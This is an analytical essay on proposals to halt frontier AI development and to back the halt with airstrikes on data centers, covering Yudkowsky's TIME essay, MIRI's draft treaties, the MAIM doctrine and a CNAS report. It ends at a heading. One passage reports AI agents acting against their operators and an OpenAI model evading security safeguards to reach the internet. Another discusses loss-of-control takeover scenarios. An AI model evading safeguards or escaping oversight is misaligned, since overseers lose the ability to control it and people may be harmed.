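# Using force to stop AI development, judged by the record of preventive war

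## What a halt would forbid and what preventive war means

Some people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone want governments to stop its development and to be willing to bomb data centers where it continues. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the idea to a wide audience in a March 2023 essay for TIME. The idea of attacking a facility because of what it may later produce is older. States have started wars and launched single raids over weapons that an enemy did not yet have, usually based on uncertain intelligence estimates, and historians can now check how accurate many of those estimates were.

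The proposals centre on a halt, meaning a ban on training AI systems above a set scale, intended to bind every country. Smaller systems, such as spam filters, would still be allowed. The proposals differ in their other terms. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems (the most capable at a given time), to last until the field has good grounds to think work can resume without catastrophe. They think this could take decades. They also want governments to first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for imposing a halt on demand, and argue that even governments that see no need for a halt should want it.

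More than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere have proposed a narrower plan, which two of them explained in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would make chips that can only run existing models instead of chips that can train new ones, so people would keep the chatbots they have.

### Why training needs a large building

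A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. Engineers start with random numbers, feed in a batch of text, measure how badly the model predicts each next piece of the text, and adjust every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The whole computation is called a training run, and engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

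By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text (round figures for illustration) would need $6 \times 10^{12} \times 2 \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, an AI chip, can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. The run would therefore take about 9,500 years on one H100, or five weeks on 100,000 of them. A treaty can therefore set its limit as a number of operations or as the computing capacity allowed in one place, measured in H100-equivalents (the capacity of one H100).

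The chips also have to combine their adjustments after each step before the next can begin, so developers join them with very fast links and usually put them in one building or on one campus. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly double that with its share of the servers and cooling. So 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts around the clock, which is more electricity than 100,000 American homes use.

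A large AI data center is hard to hide. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, pointed out in Persuasion that the Federation of American Scientists had used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025. The chips inside are also hard to replace. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly to Nvidia's designs, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Wesley Holliday, one of the Berkeley researchers, named one site to Nautilus, the Stargate facility in Texas, where OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra.

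A data center is a possible target because it stands still, depends on power lines and cooling, and concentrates scarce hardware under a few roofs. But the same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions, and a satellite photograph does not show which they are doing. Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips to reduce what a developer needs until nobody can monitor the work, possibly within a few years, and gives this as a reason to act soon.

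### The fear behind the proposals

Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work. The fear of it starts with the training method. Engineers adjust a system's numerical parameters until its behaviour looks right, but they don't know how the resulting system works. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that people understand about three percent of what happens inside AI models. If nobody can read a system's aims from its parameters, nobody can be sure that those aims are the intended ones. A wrong aim is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot, but if a system that planned better than any government had a goal that conflicted with human survival, people could not outthink it once they noticed. Barnett and Scher regard this loss of control as the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon, and human extinction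 as its likely result.

On this view, a superintelligence that nobody controls, unlike a nuclear weapon, would not serve the state that built it. It would kill everyone, including its makers, whether they worked in Beijing or San Francisco and however good their intentions. One project outside the halt would be enough to defeat it, so the halt has to cover states that never agreed to it, which is why the use of force comes up.

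Many people share some or all of this fear without supporting the use of force. Miotti names export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as the tools to use against outsiders. In autumn 2025 a call to prohibit superintelligence drew support from leading AI scientists and from political figures as far apart as Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of an extinction-level threat. Signing such a statement does not show that someone thinks doom is likely, let alone that they would support military action.

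Amodei rejects the conclusion even though he grants that the danger exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he treats the risk as one that developers and societies can make very small by building carefully, rather than as a fixed chance of disaster. He calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Trump is more sanguine, and has called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need watching.

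### Preventive war, preemption and law enforcement

A preventive war is one that a state launches to stop a possible future threat, when no attack is under way or imminent. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Israel's government feared that it would one day use the reactor to make material for them. Although a single raid is less than a war, the reasoning is the same.

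A preemptive strike is an attack on an enemy believed to be about to attack. The usual example is 5 June 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground while Egyptian divisions stood in the Sinai. Historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. This difficulty is common with preemptive strikes because the definition depends on what the attacker believed about the enemy's plans.

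In law enforcement, an authority applies a rule that already binds whoever broke it. Libya, for example, had joined a treaty that forbade its secret nuclear programme. In October 2003 German officials got the owner of the freighter *BBC China* to send the ship into an Italian port, where inspectors removed centrifuge parts bound for that programme without anyone firing a shot.

A strike on a data center could fall under any of these headings. If the host country has signed a treaty that provides for the strike, the attackers can call it enforcement. If the host has not joined the treaty, they have no treaty rule to enforce against it, and the strike is preventive, because a training run is not itself an attack and the feared harm is still some way off. A defender of the strike could reply that a run about to produce superintelligence amounts to an imminent attack. That would be a claim of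 preemption, and its strength would depend on how well the attackers know how close the run is.

The distinction matters when reading optimistic accounts of a halt. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low in a world that has coordinated on a halt, and as high in one where states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. But the low rating assumes that coordination has worked, and a government would consider striking a non-party when coordination has failed.

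### Where things stood in early December 2026

Calls to slow AI development, once made in open letters, were by then coming from the companies themselves. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts had unsuccessfully asked every AI lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Attitudes changed in 2026, after AI agents acted in ways their operators had not intended and attacked targets including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. That month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

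Another round of voluntary limits came on 30 November, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later ones. Amodei's essay of the same month also proposes legislation, with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, while calling it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The delays do hold the companies back, but only for weeks, and a company can lift a limit it set itself.

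Some American legislators wanted much more. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called in November for an urgent pause on advanced development as well as a ban. By contrast, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology, which his administration calls "super intelligence" or SI.

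Washington and Beijing were discussing narrower measures than a halt. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks.

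Xi spoke of coordinating against safety risks and keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times. Three days before Xi's meeting with Trump, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips, over Beijing's objections. Both governments were trying to manage the AI race while intending to continue it.

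Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, sought a wider agreement, a G20 compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. He cited a letter from the country's AI Security Institute, whose staff believe, though they "remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the plan does not aim to stop AI development and so far binds no one. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) adds that the plan needs the United States and China on board.

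As far as public reporting shows, no government had adopted a halt by early December 2026, let alone one backed by military force.

### The argument for force

Under the argument for force, governments should be ready to destroy a data center where a forbidden training run is under way, even in a country that never joined the halt, and should accept some risk of war in doing so. This conclusion depends on five premises.

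1. The danger is real enough to act on. Training beyond the limit carries a serious chance of producing a superintelligence that nobody controls and that kills everyone, and governments can know enough about a particular project to treat it as part of that danger.
2. A strike would stop the work, or at least delay it for long enough to matter.
3. The response would be bearable. The country under attack, which may have nuclear weapons, would not answer with something comparable to the disaster that the strike was meant to prevent.
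4. The strike is permissible, in law and in morals, even though the people in and around the building have attacked no one.
5. The stakes outweigh the remaining doubt. Whatever uncertainty is left about the other premises, the loss of all human life would be so bad that striking is still the better choice.

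## Treaty proposals backed by airstrikes

### The policy passage in TIME

Yudkowsky's essay appeared in TIME on 29 March 2023, the same day as the open letter that asked every AI lab to pause for six months. He had declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first notion of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making a superhuman system safe could take at least half as long. He also thought they would have to succeed on the first try, because a failure would kill everyone. He therefore asked for a halt with no end date.

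The halt would cover all new large training runs in every country, including government and military ones. Yudkowsky considered one exception, for systems trained only to solve problems in biology and not on text from the internet, but he would have dropped it if it complicated anything. He also wanted governments to shut down existing large clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train most AI), which would leave no member with a large working cluster to misuse later.

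Governments would also limit the computing power that anyone may use for training, and would lower the limit over the years because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computation. They would track every GPU sold and sign agreements to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad.

The strike clause concerns countries outside the agreement. If intelligence indicates that one of them is building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky writes, the members should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the halt, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The clause would permit a strike during construction, well before a training run, and intelligence is the only evidence he mentions. He later used the word "preemptively" for such a strike, though by the usual definitions it would be preventive.

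Yudkowsky also proposed that the allies say explicitly in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that the nuclear powers among them will run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely. He did not quantify that risk. If continued training kills everyone, the ranking is easy to defend, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Readers who think the danger is real but unlikely will find it much harder to defend.

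### What he clarified about nuclear weapons

Some readers took the last clause as a call to use nuclear weapons. Two days later, Yudkowsky wrote that he meant conventional strikes and still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted the allies to accept the risk that the other side would start a nuclear exchange. He also confirmed what the essay had only implied, that the rule would apply to a state outside the treaty even if it had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in reply.

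He gave the example of Britain, the United States and China coming to believe that a large GPU cluster might annihilate their populations. He argued that they would not let Russia build one, even if they were certain of nuclear retaliation, so they should tell Russia this well in advance. Otherwise, Russia might count on its nuclear threat to make them back down when they intended to strike anyway. He blamed a lack of such clarity for the start of both world wars.

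This argument concerns signalling, and Yudkowsky himself pointed out that it would hold even if the cluster were harmless. A plain warning makes two governments less likely to blunder into a war that neither expected, but it doesn't make the belief behind the warning more accurate.

He also conceded to his critics that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and that an alliance would be doing something extraordinary if it announced it would strike an outsider. He cited Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent. Without that raid, he believes, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. He didn't expect governments to adopt the plan. He applied it to states that hadn't signed because a halt that needed every country's consent could never start, while a coalition of nuclear powers might at least be able to impose one.

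In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) returns to the subject using the example of North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. He argues that if North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, diplomats should tell its government that the United States and China are terrified, and that conventional weapons will destroy the data center unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because "that wouldn't end well for them". Opponents of nuclear brinkmanship distrust this kind of forecast, but Yudkowsky would order the strike even if his forecast might be wrong.

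### The charge of inciting violence

The essay came up at a White House press briefing and drew much hostility. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his own measures might cause. Other critics, many of them libertarians by his account, said he had called for violence. Some wrongly claimed he had talked about "nuking" data centers. He recalled in 2026 that TIME had given him one day to write the piece, but he thought he had phrased the airstrike line carefully enough to show that he meant action by states.

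Yudkowsky conceded much of what his critics said. In a note added to the TIME essay the day after it appeared, he wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, because people who defy a law go to jail and guards may shoot those who try to escape. An effective treaty, he argued, may likewise mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He thought it more honest to state these consequences in writing, so that opponents could argue that the treaty was not worth them.

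He rejected the word "violence." He argued that people who say they oppose violence ordinarily mean unlawful force, and wouldn't abolish taxes or forbid anyone to punch a mugger. He didn't claim that lawful force is always right or unlawful force always wrong, and he allowed that one can make a case for John Brown, who led an armed raid against American slavery in 1859.

Yudkowsky develops the distinction further in the 2026 essay. A well-run state's force comes from a few known sources, under rules that people can learn, so anyone who pays their taxes can expect not to be shot. He wants the force behind a halt to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". An attack by a private person is none of these, and people are right to fear it.

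Some critics also argued that anyone who sincerely believes AI is about to kill everyone ought to attack AI companies, so spreading the belief invites violence. Yudkowsky replied that such attacks would be wrong and would not work. He argued that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided to close his laboratory, Google would replace him, and if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of people. He added that movements committed to nonviolence have reached their goals more often than violent ones.

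This reply also applies to governments. A state that bombed one foreign data center while dozens of others kept training would achieve about as little as a lone attacker. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, since he describes the airstrike as a way to protect a ban that has already succeeded nearly everywhere. His argument therefore does not support a government that wants to bomb first and negotiate the halt afterwards.

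His distinction is weaker for countries that never joined the treaty. A taxpayer is subject to a law, even if it is a bad one, but a country outside the treaty has accepted no law that forbids the data center. The 2023 note relied on the difference between lawful and unlawful force, which is hard to apply when the legality of the strike is in dispute. The 2026 version is stronger because a country outside the treaty can foresee a strike under a publicly announced rule and avoid it by obeying. But a protection racket with fixed prices also makes its violence predictable and avoidable. On Yudkowsky's account, a state differs from a racket because its force is licensed, and here the attackers would have issued the licence to themselves.

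### From the book to the draft treaties

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's management worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees better, but wanted the law to treat all AI companies the same.

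The book's website puts the demand into treaty language in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which kept much of the website's wording but changed who would be in charge. Both texts are illustrations, and the website's drafters admit that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law.

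Both set the same numerical limits. Members would ban any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and any post-training (further training of an existing model) above $10^{23}$. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and could be monitored, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility under inspection. According to a note on the website, the 16-chip limit is twice the one that the book called clearly safe.

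The two kinds of limit work together. At 40% of its peak speed, one H100 would need about 79 years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, and 16 of them would need about five years. So a group of chips small enough to escape inspection could not quickly complete a forbidden run, though it could perform $10^{22}$ operations in about 18 days. Many existing models were trained with more computation than the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues put the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, four times the limit, and MIRI's *Summary* of their paper cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP by 2025.

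Unlike the TIME essay, the drafts let existing chips keep running existing models. Under the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft, each member would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared sites. It would then have to update a register of them every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would help distinguish training from the ordinary running of models. If these methods could not distinguish the two, operators would have to switch the hardware off.

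Limits on chips alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP could match what $10^{24}$ achieves now. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, though they concede that banning research is normally a bad idea. They also suggest that members might consider extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence.

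### Inspections and disputes

Evidence of cheating would come mostly from members' intelligence services and from whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. A member that suspected another could demand an explanation, and the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the demand and five days to answer it. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an answer.

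A member that isn't satisfied with the answer can ask the treaty's executive council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's call. Until then, officials from other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what both drafts call Protective Actions.

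All of this works best against a country that has signed. The council can ask a non-party for information, but a non-party has no treaty duty to admit inspectors. The evidence against it would come almost entirely from satellites, intercepted messages, defectors and spies. Attackers would therefore have less chance to check their suspicions on the ground before striking a non-party than before striking a signatory.

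### Article XII and its Protective Actions

Article XII is almost word for word the same in both drafts. It opens with a claim that the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter may require action before anyone has built a superintelligence, which stretches that right a long way. Then it sets out this sequence:

1. A member state has "credible evidence" that some state or other actor, whether or not it has joined, is working toward superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to.
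2. Milder measures come first, such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Emergencies and "time-sensitive situations" are exempt from this step.
3. As a last resort, the member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, use military force to disable or destroy them, or physically disable the facilities. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must keep harm to civilians low "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
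4. When the action begins, or as soon as security permits, the attacker publishes a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and promises to stop once they hold.
5. The action ends when the treaty body certifies that the work has ceased, when inspectors have verified the surrender or destruction of the chips, or when the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed. It may not serve as a pretext for annexing territory, changing a regime or taking resources.
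6. Other members agree not to treat a measured action as aggression and not to take reprisals.
7. The executive council reviews the action afterwards. If it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the same penalties as for other violations.

The council may recommend a strike, but Article XII also allows a single member to carry one out without a vote, on evidence that it alone finds credible. Scher and colleagues see little alternative, since no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling.

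The requirement to try milder measures first is a weaker safeguard than it looks. MIRI summarizes the article as allowing force only in emergencies or "after exhausting the alternatives". The text requires only that other approaches come first, and sets no minimum time for sanctions to work. How often governments could invoke the emergency exception depends on how fast a country could break out of the halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a breakout may be quick because their plan leaves the chips in existence, whereas a country that had to rebuild the whole industry might need a decade or more.

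A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s and began training would pass the $10^{24}$ limit in about seven hours, and could finish a run a hundred times larger in about a month. Sanctions rarely change a government's mind that quickly, so the members could plausibly claim an emergency and skip the second step almost every time a government did this at a large declared site. The harsher halt proposed in the TIME essay would have left more time, but it would also have shut down the AI services that people now use.

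The promise not to retaliate also has a gap. It might keep China, as a member, from reacting to an American raid on a third country, but it does not bind the third country if that country never joined.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on its centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025, and Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that states use such measures, but whether the measures worked is a separate question.

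### Two councils

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency, open to all treaty members and governed by a 15-seat executive council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, and the treaty's other members would elect ten more. This is the Security Council's layout without the veto. Each seat would have one vote and most decisions would need a majority, so the rest of the council could outvote the United States or China.

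Scher and colleagues instead start with a coalition led by the United States and China. At first, the two countries would be the only members of the executive council, and they would decide by consensus. A training run in the monitored range would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI, and that a small council can respond faster when the technology changes.

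The difference matters most after a strike. Under the website's plan, a majority of 15 states could rule that an American raid had been unnecessary. The November plan would require the United States to agree to that ruling, because the two governments best able to carry out a strike would each have a veto over any finding against themselves. The vetoes may be necessary to get them to join, but they mean the review would mainly constrain other countries.

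In both plans, the head of the technical body can tighten the limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, and the change stands for thirty days before the council must confirm it. This makes sense for a technology that develops quickly, but it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's requirement that force be predictable, because a project that was legal one day could break the rules the next.

Under the website draft, a country that withdraws remains subject to Article XII, like any other non-party. It must first give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable.

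### A wartime coalition as the model

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), by a member of its Technical Governance Team, argues that defensive military coalitions are a better precedent for an AI treaty than nuclear nonproliferation, which most people think of first. States form such coalitions to defeat an urgent external threat. Nonproliferation mostly keeps an existing weapon from spreading and lets the states that already have it keep it, whereas MIRI's treaty would stop everyone, including superpowers, from building dangerous AI at all.

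The coalition model is also meant to explain why rivals would sign. Athens and Sparta, rivals for the leadership of Greece, fought on the same side against Persia, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. Proponents argue that if American and Chinese leaders saw superintelligence as a comparable threat, they would set aside their rivalry and accept large costs. At its peak, US spending on the Second World War exceeded 40% of annual GDP, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less.

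In almost all of the wartime examples, the enemy already had armies in the field when the rivals joined forces. The threat was evident without expert forecasts, as when Germany invaded the Soviet Union. MIRI concedes that one could object that the AI threat is neither clear nor external, but expects it to become clearer with time. Until it does, the coalition would have to form on the basis of a prediction, much as a government considering preventive war has to act on one.

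The model has a harsher consequence for those who refuse to join. MIRI argues that a wartime coalition exists to defeat an enemy, not to deter one as NATO does. It expects some powerful actors to be so drawn to the wealth and power superintelligence seems to promise that no threat would deter them, and it wants the coalition to make it impossible for anyone to build the technology unsafely. Yet in a paper the same team published that month, Scher and colleagues call Article XII a deterrence regime and want airstrikes available partly to deter even actors who mistakenly expect to benefit. Yudkowsky's hope that the force will be "avoided" also depends on deterrence working. If MIRI is right that some builders cannot be deterred, the coalition should expect to carry out strikes from time to time, and the risk of war would recur for as long as the halt lasted.

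A halt would gain little time if countries outside the treaty kept developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, the next country might take a couple of years. They expect nearly every other state to join if those two lead, in return for security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses, or under pressure from sanctions where those incentives aren't enough.

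The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft is blunter about holdouts. Only members may own or operate chips that, if unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, and would need the agency's permission to sell them even ordinary processors made with any manufacturing process from the past decade or so. According to a note in the draft, a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory is comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and other states must treat it accordingly. A country that stayed out because it doubted the danger would therefore face trade restrictions on much modern computing hardware before anyone discussed a strike.

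### What the texts leave to judgment

| Text | Who decides on a strike | On what evidence | After which milder steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME essay | The allied countries, by no stated procedure | Intelligence that an outsider is building a GPU cluster | A public statement of the policy |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft | Any member; a council of 15 reviews it afterwards | "Credible evidence", with a presumption about runs over the limit | Sanctions, asset and visa restrictions, and an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies |
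| Scher and colleagues | Any member; initially the United States and China review it afterwards | "Credible evidence" | The same steps, with the same exception |
| *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* | The great powers that have signed | In the North Korean example, an unmonitored data center with stolen chips | Diplomacy and an explicit warning |

None of these texts states how sure a government has to be. "Credible evidence" could mean one defector's story or a year of satellite images. The phrase also doesn't specify what the evidence must show. Satellites can show that a large data center exists, and a spy might learn that a forbidden training run is under way inside, but neither can establish that the run would produce a superintelligence.

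The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft avoids this last difficulty by defining any unauthorized development over the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An attacker need only show that the run was too large. But exceeding the limit doesn't reliably show that a particular system is dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous, and they chose a low limit for that reason. Dozens of models had already exceeded it by 2025 without producing a superintelligence. A cautious limit makes sense in a treaty because better algorithms will let future runs of the same size produce more capable models. With such a limit, however, a government could prove a violation and still not know whether the facility it planned to bomb was a threat.

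## Strikes between rival states without a treaty

A government might attack a foreign data center even with no treaty to enforce, because it fears what a rival would do with the AI inside. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that this fear will lead great powers to threaten one another's AI projects, and that the threats could keep the peace if governments manage them well. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers.

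### The logic of MAIM

If one state rushes to build superintelligence and loses control of it, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, its rivals face a state that could outproduce and outfight them, and might find a way to disable their nuclear forces. Either outcome threatens a rival's survival, so the rival can want the project stopped without knowing which one to expect. MIRI's argument depends only on the loss of control. A general who thinks a superintelligence will obey its makers could still accept the case for MAIM, because that belief gives him more reason to worry about a foreign one.

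Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of measures against such a project:

1. espionage
2. covert sabotage
3. open cyberattacks
4. physical attacks on data centers or their power supply
5. wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

They expect the lower rungs to do most of the work.

Under MAIM, states would keep competing to develop AI, keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and deter only a bid for dominance. The three authors reject a moratorium because states lack reliable ways to check on each other. They also reject an American project to reach superintelligence first because rivals would notice it and respond. MAIM has no FLOP limit and no council, so each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

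Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the proposal partly as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and will therefore use force to prevent it. Hendrycks and his co-authors go further and claim that a rough form of MAIM already exists, because large AI projects are conspicuous and fragile and any one capable rival could disrupt them. To make this situation safer, they advise governments to tell each other which projects they consider destabilizing, make the steps of escalation clear, put data centers far from cities and accept AI-assisted inspections.

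Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a standing threat of preventive attack, which makes it less like mutual assured destruction than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, and it can wait because enough of its weapons would survive. A state following MAIM has to act before the event it fears, based on an estimate of what its rival is about to achieve, and it may lose the chance if it waits.

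Such a threat deters only if each government believes that the other takes superintelligence seriously, would attack to prevent it, and would either succeed or start a war. No public evidence shows that the leaders in Washington and Beijing believe all of this. The absence of attacks so far doesn't help to show whether they do, because neither government would attack if it thought its rival was still far from superintelligence.

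### The CNAS report and its headlines

On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks but is less capable than superintelligence. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting whether it will arrive, and works through the choices that the United States and China would face, from when both are pursuing it to when both have it.

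He makes nine recommendations. One is to run a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI". Another is to open diplomatic channels with China and put AGI on their agenda.

Stokes also says that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he calls missiles and bombs the final option and "the most dangerous", with the greatest risk of escalation. At an online event on 3 September, he said that agencies including the Department of Defense should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

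The TechRadar headline presented this as an instruction to bomb. The article also says Stokes suggests rapid escalation if cyberattacks fail, but no passage it quotes recommends this. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, came closer to what Stokes wrote by using the word "consider". OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, left out that word and described the strikes as a proposal.

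The headlines exaggerate, but Stokes does want the government to study whether strikes are feasible, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. The players in an exercise could well conclude that no strike would be worth the risk. Think tanks already run similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series at RAND, an American research institute, in which participants respond to an AI crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor. The idea of striking first was already part of the American debate. A commentary posted by CNAS (2025) the previous December listed military preemption among the proposed policies for AGI, and urged humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

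China's state-run press took the report as a threat. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also noted that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and warned that ideas like these could become official policy in the same way. The editorial shows how easily the other side can read a proposal to study an option as a plan to use it, though it is poor evidence of what the Chinese government would do after a strike.

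Stokes's recommendation also counts against the claim that MAIM already exists. If American officials still need an exercise to work out when and how they would intervene, Chinese officials can hardly know what would trigger an attack.

### Why a state attacks a rising rival

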